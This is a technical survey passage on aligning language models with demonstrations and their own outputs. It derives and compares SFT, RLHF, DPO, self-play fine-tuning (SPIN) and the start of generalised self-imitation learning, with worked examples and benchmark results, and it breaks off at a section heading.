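# Aligning language models with demonstrations and their own outputs: self-imitation, self-play, self-distillation and self-steering

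## How language models learn from demonstrations and from preferences

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it to predict each next word in a huge collection of documents, a stage called pre-training. A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In the technical literature, "alignment" usually means this further training.

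A demonstration pairs a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate, written by a person or a stronger model. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training usually uses demonstrations first and preference pairs afterwards. Researchers disagree about which is more expensive. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, consider demonstrations more expensive, while Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, treat human preference labels as the expense to avoid. Both can be right, since a developer who already has demonstrations would still have to pay for preference labels.

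A growing number of methods train the model on its own answers, either to get more out of demonstrations or to avoid collecting new human labels. Some treat these answers as bad examples to move away from. Others score them with a reward computed from the demonstrations, correct them against a better-informed copy of the model, or turn them into preference pairs. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), so the results may not carry over to much larger commercial models.

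### Imitation as a matching of probabilities

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it produces an answer $y$ one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

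Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts $\theta$ so that the demonstrations become likely. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrated answers:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a demonstrated answer the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.09 and a loss of 2.41. Most of that loss comes from the middle token, so training can reduce it most by raising that token's probability. Robotics researchers have long used the same procedure, which they call behaviour cloning, with the expert's movements in place of tokens.

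SFT also has a reading as distance reduction. Write $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's own policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the gap between two distributions, and in the direction from demonstrator to model it splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\left[\log \pi_E(y|x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

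The first term does not contain $\theta$, so training cannot change it. The second, averaged over prompts, is the SFT loss. Minimising the SFT loss therefore minimises this divergence, known as the forward KL. With unlimited demonstrations and a model able to represent any distribution, SFT would reproduce the demonstrator exactly. The case for the alternatives starts from the fact that neither condition holds in practice.

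### Errors that compound

During SFT the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding tokens, but when it generates an answer, it predicts each token from the ones it has already generated. One bad token can put it in a context unlike anything in the demonstrations, where its next prediction is less reliable, so errors can accumulate as the answer continues.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave the standard account of this problem. Let a policy make a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, measured in situations that the expert produced. If one step costs at most 1, then over $T$ steps the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$, where mistakes without consequences would add only $T\epsilon$. They also cite a sequence-prediction example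 in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The formula applies to a chain of two-valued outputs in which each slip flips all later outputs to the wrong value until another slip flips them back. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a sequence of 10 outputs contains 0.52 mistakes on average, and a sequence of 100 contains 28.7. If the same predictor were always given correct earlier outputs, it would average 0.1 mistakes over 10 outputs and 1 over 100.

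Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds those labels to the data and trains again. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong step can add to that shortfall if the expert takes over afterwards. For a language model, this would mean paying someone to continue thousands of half-finished, partly wrong answers. Several newer methods can be read as attempts to get DAgger's benefit without a human expert.

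Later work both strengthens the $T^2$ result and limits how far it applies to language models. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can beat quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does. But in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the number of demonstrations a model needs does not grow with length when it is trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss of SFT. This holds if the model can represent the expert and uses the same parameters at every step, and if the total reward stays within a fixed range. This is because the log loss fits the distribution over complete answers, and two policies with nearly the same distribution over complete answers must earn nearly the same score on any bounded measure of quality. In their experiments on a simulated walking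 robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. A simplified language-generation test gave similar but less clear results.

The weak point is the assumption that the model can represent the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They constructed cases in which some available policy is within a squared distance $\epsilon^2$ of the expert, but next-token training returns one at a squared distance of order $\epsilon^2 T$. They also proved that any objective that sums per-token losses has this defect in the worst case, including the objectives of interactive methods like DAgger.

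Compounding errors are a real risk when a model cannot match its demonstrator, which is common when a small model copies a large one. Training on the model's own answers may reduce that risk, but there is no general guarantee. Papers that propose replacements for SFT tend to cite Ross and colleagues as if their work had settled the question. For example, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes compounding errors as a failure that training on the model's own outputs avoids, which is too strong a claim given the theorems proved since Ross and colleagues' work.

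### Forward and reverse KL when the model cannot match the data

When a model cannot match the demonstrator, the loss determines which errors it makes. Suppose a prompt asks for a letter with a greeting and a closing line, each either formal or informal. The demonstrator writes a wholly formal letter 60% of the time, a wholly informal one 35% of the time, and mixes the styles in the remaining 5%. The model is too simple to coordinate the two lines, so it makes each one formal independently with the same probability $p$. Its letters are then wholly formal with probability $p^2$, mixed with probability $2p(1-p)$, and wholly informal with probability $(1-p)^2$. No value of $p$ makes these 60%, 5% and 35%.

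The forward KL, which SFT minimises, averages over the demonstrator's letters. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_E)$, averages over the model's own. Minimising each gives a quite different correspondent:

| Policy | Formal | Mixed | Informal | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with lowest forward KL ($p = 0.625$) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
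| Model with lowest reverse KL ($p \approx 0.945$) | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 1.39 | 0.42 |

The forward fit keeps some probability on both of the demonstrator's habits, but nearly half its letters are of a kind the demonstrator hardly ever writes. The reverse fit produces few such letters, because its objective penalises each one, but it also produces almost no informal letters. The literature calls the first behaviour mass-covering or mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, a mode being a peak of the distribution. The forward fit here is better described as mean-seeking, the term *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) uses when a model less expressive than its teacher settles between the peaks.

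Xiao and colleagues use this contrast to argue that alignment should use the reverse KL, because the aim is to produce a subset of good answers reliably. The argument is reasonable when the demonstrations vary in quality or when any good answer will do. It is weaker when variety matters, as it would to someone who wanted informal letters.

Reverse KL is not reliably better, and some direct tests favour forward KL. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two on a 3-billion-parameter model that learned from a teacher's output probabilities. On questions about news that was new to the model, accuracy was 38.00% with forward KL and 11.00% with reverse KL. On a tool-use task, where the model already scored 34.02% before training, the figures were 66.30% and 55.67%. The gap is likely larger on news because reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, which provide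 little training signal about a new fact if the model never states it. The comparison is somewhat biased towards forward KL, because the experimenters kept every other setting at the value they had used with forward KL. But Shenfeld and colleagues, whose derivation calls for reverse KL, also found that forward KL worked best in practice.

### From preferences to a reward, and back to a loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that has usually been through SFT, which then serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_l$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring $y_w$ depends only on the difference in reward:

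$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The policy then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without this penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and that even partial progress towards that point makes the output repetitive and less fluent. The penalty also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are accurate.

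This objective has an exact solution, on which much of the later work depends. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms, solving for $r$ and substituting the result turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is smallest, at zero, when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. So the optimum is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its scaled reward.

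If the forward-KL letter writer is the reference and annotators give consistent letters a reward of 1 and mixed letters 0, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the probability of each consistent kind is multiplied by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ before rescaling. After rescaling, formal letters go from 0.39 to about 0.66, mixed letters from 0.47 to 0.11, and informal letters from 0.14 to 0.24. At $\beta = 0.1$ mixed letters almost disappear. Formal letters stay 2.8 times as common as informal ones at either setting, because both get the same reward. The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which the two-line letter writer cannot. A limited model can only approach $\pi^*$, and the substitution shows that it does so by minimising a reverse KL.

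*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, uses this to explain forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. It argues that SFT preserves less than training with reverse KL, even though its objective is mass-covering. Forward KL, which SFT minimises, spreads the policy over the new target and takes probability away from old behaviour, while reverse KL can shift one peak towards the target and leave the others alone. The book supports this explanation with an illustration, so experiments are needed to show whether it holds for a given method.

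RLHF needs a separate reward model and repeated generation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both by reading the closed form backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

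$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms inside is a log-ratio score, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs in which the rejected answer currently scores higher.

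The shortcut allows DPO to shift probability to answers that the reference policy never produces. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a case with three possible answers in which the reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the only recorded preference favours the first over the second. RLHF puts all the probability on the first answer. The DPO loss is just as low for a policy that gives the first answer 0.1 and the third, which might be nonsense, 0.9, because the loss involves only the recorded pair and the second answer has gone to zero either way. In the closed form, the third answer's probability would stay at zero because it is a multiple of the reference probability, but the DPO loss does not enforce that constraint once the policy in training has replaced $\pi^*$.

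It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat RLHF in tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues cite a later comparison on dialogue data in which GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the RLHF model's answer better in 42% of cases and the DPO model's better in 30%. The rest were ties.

These methods also differ in whether training is on-policy, with answers from the current model, or off-policy, with answers from a fixed set. SFT is off-policy. RLHF is on-policy because the model keeps generating new answers as it changes. Basic DPO is off-policy, although developers can sample fresh pairs between rounds. The choice between on-policy and off-policy data is separate from the direction of the KL, even though SFT combines off-policy data with forward KL and RLHF combines on-policy data with reverse KL. For example,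 a student model can generate the text itself and still minimise the forward KL to a teacher's probabilities at each token.

DPO also made it easy to do something like preference learning with demonstrations. Its loss requires a better and a worse answer, so a demonstration can serve as the better answer and the model can generate the worse one.

### Two names with several meanings

The term "self-imitation" comes from reinforcement learning. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues (2018) used it for a method in which an agent stores its past attempts at a task and learns to repeat those that turned out better than it had expected. Xiao and colleagues use the term almost in reverse. In their method, generalised self-imitation learning (GSIL), the policy imitates demonstrations, and its own answers serve as the contrast, so the training signal on those answers has the opposite sign.

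In alignment training, and in the rest of this report, "self-steering" means training a copy of the model to write preference pairs from which the model then learns, as in self-steering optimisation (SSO). Other researchers use the term for planning, where one language model writes a procedure that directs other models while they generate text, without changing any model's parameters. "Steering" alone often means editing activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Neither planning nor activation editing produces preference pairs. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists several activation-editing techniques, including one that uses the difference between activations recorded under contrasting conditions.

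### What each family of methods takes as input

The most practical difference between the methods is what a developer needs to use them. Extra prompts, meaning prompts without a demonstrated answer, are usually easy to get. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, emphasize that a reward computed from demonstrations can score answers to these prompts, while self-play fine-tuning needs a demonstration for every prompt. A judge decides which of the model's answers are good, and can be a person, a reward model, another language model, or a program that checks a mathematical result. Written principles, which are instructions about good behaviour in ordinary language, can replace labels, for example when a language model compares answers using a rubric. Shenfeld and colleagues note that earlier forms of self-distillation used behavioural guidelines where theirs uses demonstrations.

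| Family | Demonstrations | Extra prompts | Judge | Written principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | No | None | No |
| Self-play fine-tuning and GSIL | Yes | No | None; the demonstration always counts as better | No |
| Reward derived from demonstrations | Yes | Optional | The derived reward | No |
| Self-distillation | Yes, shown to the teacher copy | No | The teacher copy | In earlier forms |
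| Training on selected own answers | For the starting model | Yes | A checking program or a language model | Sometimes, as a rubric |
| Self-steering | For the starting model | Yes | None separate | Yes |
| RLHF | For the starting model | Yes | People, through a reward model | No |
| DPO | For the starting model | No | People, through recorded pairs | No |

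## Contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers: self-play fine-tuning

A model that has been through SFT still writes answers that differ from its demonstrations, sometimes in obvious ways. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, give an example. When they asked a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model how commuters in Southampton usually travel, it replied that 55% drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures that it had probably made up. The demonstration for the same prompt began by admitting to having no current data and then named buses as the usual choice in the past. Their method, self-play fine-tuning or SPIN, uses such differences as its training signal. One round has four steps:

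1. For each demonstration prompt $x$, sample an answer $y'$ from the current model, $\pi_t$.
2. Pair $y'$ with the demonstration $y$, and mark the demonstration as better.
3. Train a new version of the model on these pairs with a loss like DPO's, using $\pi_t$ as the reference policy.
4. Replace $\pi_t$ with the new version and start again.

The loss in step 3 is

$$L_{\mathrm{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$$

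Because $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Unlike DPO, self-play fine-tuning gets its pairs without an annotator and changes the reference policy every round.

### The game behind the loss

Chen and colleagues derive this loss without assuming anything about human preferences. They start from a two-player game in which the main player is a function $f(x,y)$ that should give high scores to demonstrations and low scores to answers from $\pi_t$. The average gap between these scores, $\mathbb{E}[f(x,y) - f(x,y')]$, has no upper limit, so maximising it directly could keep lowering the scores of the model's answers forever. They therefore pass the gap through a decreasing convex function $\ell$ and minimise the result. The logistic function above flattens out as the gap grows, so widening the gap further barely reduces the loss.

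The opponent is a policy whose answers should score as highly as possible under $f$ without moving too far from $\pi_t$. Its objective is the RLHF objective with $f$ as the reward, $\pi_t$ as the reference policy and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, so it has the same kind of solution: $\pi_t(y|x)\exp(f(x,y)/\lambda)$, rescaled to add up to 1. In general, no setting of the network's parameters need produce exactly that distribution. Chen and colleagues get round this by allowing only scores of the form

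$$f(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}$$

With this choice, $\pi_t \exp(f/\lambda)$ equals $\pi_\theta$, so the best main player found in training is also the best opponent, and the next round can use it unchanged. Putting this $f$ into $\ell$ gives $L_{\mathrm{SPIN}}$. SPIN uses two successive versions of one language model as the generator and discriminator, whereas generative adversarial networks, an older technique, train two separate networks, with the generator trained to produce outputs that the discriminator mistakes for real data.

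### Where training stops, and how far one round goes

The paper's main theorem is about when the game ends. Let $\pi_E$ be the distribution of the demonstrations, as before, and suppose that the model can represent it. If $\pi_t$ equals $\pi_E$, no policy has a lower loss than $\pi_t$, so another round need not change the model. If $\pi_t$ differs from $\pi_E$, another policy has a lower loss for some value of $\lambda$.

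The proof of the first half uses symmetry. When demonstrations and samples come from the same distribution, any two answers are as likely to appear in one order as in the other. A policy that gains $\ell(z)$ on one ordering must then accept $\ell(-z)$ on the other, and because $\ell$ is convex, the average of the two is at least $\ell(0)$, which is the loss of a policy that stays where it is. For the second half, Chen and colleagues calculate the loss of the policy $\pi_E$ itself and increase $\lambda$ from zero. The loss starts at $\ell(0)$ and changes at the rate

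$$\ell'(0)\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\|\pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_E)\right]$$

Since $\ell'(0)$ is negative, the loss falls below $\ell(0)$ whenever the two distributions differ, at least for small $\lambda$.

For the logistic loss, the paper also gives the exact result of a round:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

To see why, take any two answers $a$ and $b$. The pair with $a$ as demonstration and $b$ as sample has probability $\pi_E(a)\pi_t(b)$, and the reverse pair has probability $\pi_E(b)\pi_t(a)$. The logistic loss is lowest when the difference in score between $a$ and $b$ equals the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities. The best score is therefore $\log(\pi_E/\pi_t)$ plus a constant, and setting it equal to $\lambda\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ gives the formula. This result assumes that the model can represent $\pi_{t+1}$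 and that training finds the lowest possible loss.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The demonstrations give A 60% of the time and B 40%, the old policy gives each half the time, and $\lambda = 1$. A pair with A as demonstration and B as sample has probability $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, and the reverse pair has probability $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. In the remaining cases both answers are the same and the pair has no effect on training. The formula gives A the weight $0.5 \times (0.6/0.5) = 0.6$ and B the weight $0.5 \times (0.4/0.5) = 0.4$, so a single round reproduces the proportions in the demonstrations exactly. The loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.683, because even a perfect judge could do little better than guess which answer was the demonstration.

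With $\lambda = 5$, the same round would take A only from 0.50 to 0.52. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it would overshoot to 0.98. The theorem identifies where training should stop, but it does not show that repeated rounds reach that point. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, prove that they do if $\lambda$ is at least 1, because each exact round then multiplies the forward KL from the demonstrator by at most $1 - 1/\lambda$. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in three of their four rounds. That value is outside the range of the proof and small enough for repeated exact rounds to diverge.

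### The original results, round by round

The experiment started from a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had trained by SFT on about 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat collection. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues, so the model had seen the demonstrations before. Each round had two passes over the data. From the second round onwards, the training set also included the previous round's samples, which doubled it to 100,000 pairs. The table gives the average over the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking at the time, and the scores on three of them. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and MMLU tests academic knowledge.

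| Model | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |

After four rounds, SPIN scored 5.02 points above the starting model and 5.93 above the model given one more pass of SFT. A related model, trained by DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged, averaged 61.31, between SPIN's scores after the first and second rounds. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of SPIN's gain, and MMLU fell slightly. Five of the six benchmarks are multiple choice, so they barely measure how well the model writes. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades written answers out of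 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 after three rounds.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether training longer on the first round's pairs would work as well as drawing fresh samples. Extra passes over those pairs brought only small gains after the second pass and never matched the performance of round 2, which supports sampling again.

These scores are now only of historical interest, since Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from 2025, scores 84.91 on GSM8K before any SPIN training. The comparison between SPIN and SFT on the same demonstrations still matters, and later tests make SPIN's advantage look much smaller.

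Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, repeated the experiment with the same starting model, 50,000 UltraChat prompts and a different set of ten benchmarks. The starting model averaged 38.56. SPIN peaked at 41.14 in its third round, about half a point above SFT on 50,000 demonstrations (40.65), but slipped to 40.62 by the fifth. SFT on the full 200,000 demonstrations scored higher than either, at 42.01. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, also found that SPIN's average fell after an early peak.

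The two papers disagree most about the effect of further SFT. In the original experiment, another pass lowered the GSM8K score by about a point. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, SFT on the same 200,000 dialogues raised the score from 25.85 to 42.25, which is higher than SPIN scored in either paper. The later run used two passes instead of one, and other settings may have differed. Chen and colleagues' claim that SFT could gain nothing more from these demonstrations therefore seems to depend on how they ran SFT.

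Li and colleagues compared the methods on three models, using Chen and colleagues' published code for SPIN, 50,000 UltraChat examples and five random seeds. Averaging their scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks gives:

| Model | Start | SFT | SPIN, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 |

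On GSM8K, SPIN still scored slightly higher than SFT, with 86.31 against 85.67 for Qwen3-4B and 39.13 against 36.94 for Mistral-7B. Both research teams were proposing a replacement for SPIN, so they had some interest in it doing badly, but they had no similar reason to favour SFT. I would conclude only that the two methods are roughly equal on average, with SPIN possibly better at mathematics.

### Is the demonstration always the better answer?

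The argument that SPIN improves a model has three premises: that the demonstration is better than the model's sample, that the model can represent the demonstrations' distribution, and that matching this distribution is the right aim.

Some of the examples in Chen and colleagues' paper support the claim that demonstrations are better. One prompt contains two addresses in Bonn and asks if they are the same place. The demonstration correctly answers no and the starting model answers yes, so training the model away from its own answer is clearly right. The case is less clear for the Southampton question. After one round, the model said it had no up-to-date statistics and then described the town's buses, trains, ferries and cycle routes. Chen and colleagues count this as an improvement, closer to the demonstration and more detailed. But in the next round the algorithm marks the model's new answer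 to that prompt as worse than the demonstration, however good it is.

Li and colleagues argue that, for a fair number of prompts, the demonstration may be no better than the model's sample, or partly worse, so the model learns from misleading comparisons. They do not measure how often this happens. It is likely to be more common with newer models, since OpenAI models from 2023 or earlier wrote the UltraChat answers. At the start of a round, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_t$, so every log-ratio score is zero and the loss gives a pair of nearly equal answers as much weight as a pair in which the sample is clearly worse.

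SPIN's theorem holds despite this objection, because it does not need the demonstration to be better. If A is the correct answer in the two-answer example and B is a mistake, 40% of the informative pairs mark a mistake as better than a correct answer, but the round ends at exactly 60/40. "Better" in SPIN's pairs means "came from the demonstrations", and over many draws the opposing pairs balance out to give the demonstrations' proportions.

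Real training sets usually have only one demonstration per prompt, so they contain no opposing pairs for the same prompt. The model has to generalise from the differences between demonstrations and samples across the whole training set, and some of those differences are stylistic. In another of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how the economy of Horsham, an English town, compares with those of its neighbours. The demonstrator replies that it has no access to the latest data and suggests where to look. After three rounds, the model's answer opened with nearly the same disclaimer but then cited a forecast of 2.3% annual growth from a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC. The model had learned to open like the demonstrator, but not to be as cautious. We can't tell from one example how common this kind of error is, but it is to be expected when answers are labelled only by where they came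 from.

### Can the model represent the demonstrations?

Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly. Li and colleagues make a similar assumption and list it among their limitations. A short calculation shows what can happen without it. At the start of a round every pair has the same weight, so the gradient of the SPIN loss, averaged over all possible pairs, is

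$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = -\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y'|x)\right]\right)$$

The second expectation is zero. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so the increases and decreases cancel when averaged over the model's own answers. The remaining term is the gradient of the SFT loss multiplied by $\lambda/2$. On average, the first step of every SPIN round therefore points in the same direction as an SFT step, and SPIN does not move a model that has already reached the minimum of the SFT loss.

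When the model cannot match the data, contrasting demonstrations with its own answers does not by itself turn mean-seeking behaviour into mode-seeking. The letter writer from the earlier example, which could not coordinate its greeting with its closing line, is one such model. SFT leaves it at $p = 0.625$, where 47% of its letters mix the two styles. SPIN's loss is convex in this simple case and has its minimum at the same point, so further rounds would change nothing.

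This result describes an ideal case with unlimited demonstrations and SFT run to completion. In practice, SFT makes a few passes over a limited set and stops early. A SPIN round also takes many steps, and after the first step the model has moved away from $\pi_t$ but still trains against $\pi_t$'s answers. The rejected answers then affect the direction of training, which can make even the demonstrations less likely. Any lasting difference between SPIN and SFT must come from these departures from the ideal case. This makes the near parity in Li and colleagues' results less surprising and suggests that the size of SPIN's advantage will depend heavily on training settings.

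### Is matching the demonstrations the right aim?

If training works as the theorem describes, the model ends up as good as the source of its demonstrations and no better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution limits performance, and Zeng and colleagues likewise describe the outcome of SPIN as a demonstration-level policy. The title of Chen and colleagues' paper refers to turning weak models into strong ones, but "strong" can only mean as strong as the demonstrator. In this experiment the demonstrator was another language model, although the paper often calls that model's answers human.

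SPIN always treats the demonstration as the winner, so an answer that improves on it still counts as a loss. The comparison with game-playing programs is misleading in this respect. Chen and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, as an inspiration. But the rules of Go determine the winner, so a program can discover moves that no human has played and learn that they work.

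A model that matches the demonstrations also reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes. If B is wrong in the two-answer example, a model that matches the data perfectly answers B 40% of the time. Training with a reward that favoured A would raise the probability of A above 60%.

It is hard to tell how close the experiments came to this ceiling. The gains per round in the original experiment were 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one, and both changes make a round's steps smaller. Li and colleagues ran their own variant of SPIN on Qwen3-4B for six rounds with fixed settings, and its average score levelled off after the third. This is better evidence of a limit, but it does not show that the quality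 of the demonstrations caused it.

The ceiling set by the demonstrations may be too far away to matter for a weak model learning from an expert, but it matters much more when the model is already about as good as its demonstrator. Chen and colleagues suggest letting the target distribution change during training, but then someone would have to supply better answers or judge which of the model's answers are better, which is work that SPIN avoids.

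## Self-imitation learning by estimating density ratios

SPIN learns from pairs, so its loss depends only on how far a demonstration scores above the model's own answer. Generalised self-imitation learning (GSIL) also uses demonstrations and the model's own answers, but scores each one separately. Xiao and colleagues derive it from the reverse KL and aim to make training nearly as simple as SFT.

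### From the reverse KL to a reward

GSIL starts from the objective

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_E) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_E(y|x)}\right]$$

This objective is hard to minimise directly because the dataset contains only samples of the demonstrator's answers, so $\pi_E(y|x)$, the probability that the demonstrator would give a particular answer, is unknown. The density ratio also changes whenever the policy does, so an estimate made at one step is out of date at the next.

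The older way to avoid this problem is adversarial imitation learning, which Li and colleagues describe as a game between a policy and a reward. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score well with the discriminator, and the two steps alternate. Zeng and colleagues note that language-model versions of this approach train on the model's own answers, as SPIN does. Xiao and colleagues consider alternating between the two steps too complex and unstable for large models.

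Their way out is to add and subtract the log-probability of the answer under the old policy $\pi_t$. Minimising the reverse KL is then the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_t)$$

The two $\pi_t$ terms cancel, so nothing has changed except the form. But the form is now that of the RLHF objective, with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy, a penalty constant of 1, and the reward

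$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}$$

This reward is positive for answers that the demonstrator gives more often than the old model does, and negative for answers that the demonstrator gives less often. It stays fixed for a whole round because neither distribution in it depends on $\theta$. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the demonstrations gave A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the old model gave each half the time, so the reward is $\log 1.2 = 0.18$ for A and $\log 0.8 = -0.22$ for B.

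### A classifier that is also the policy

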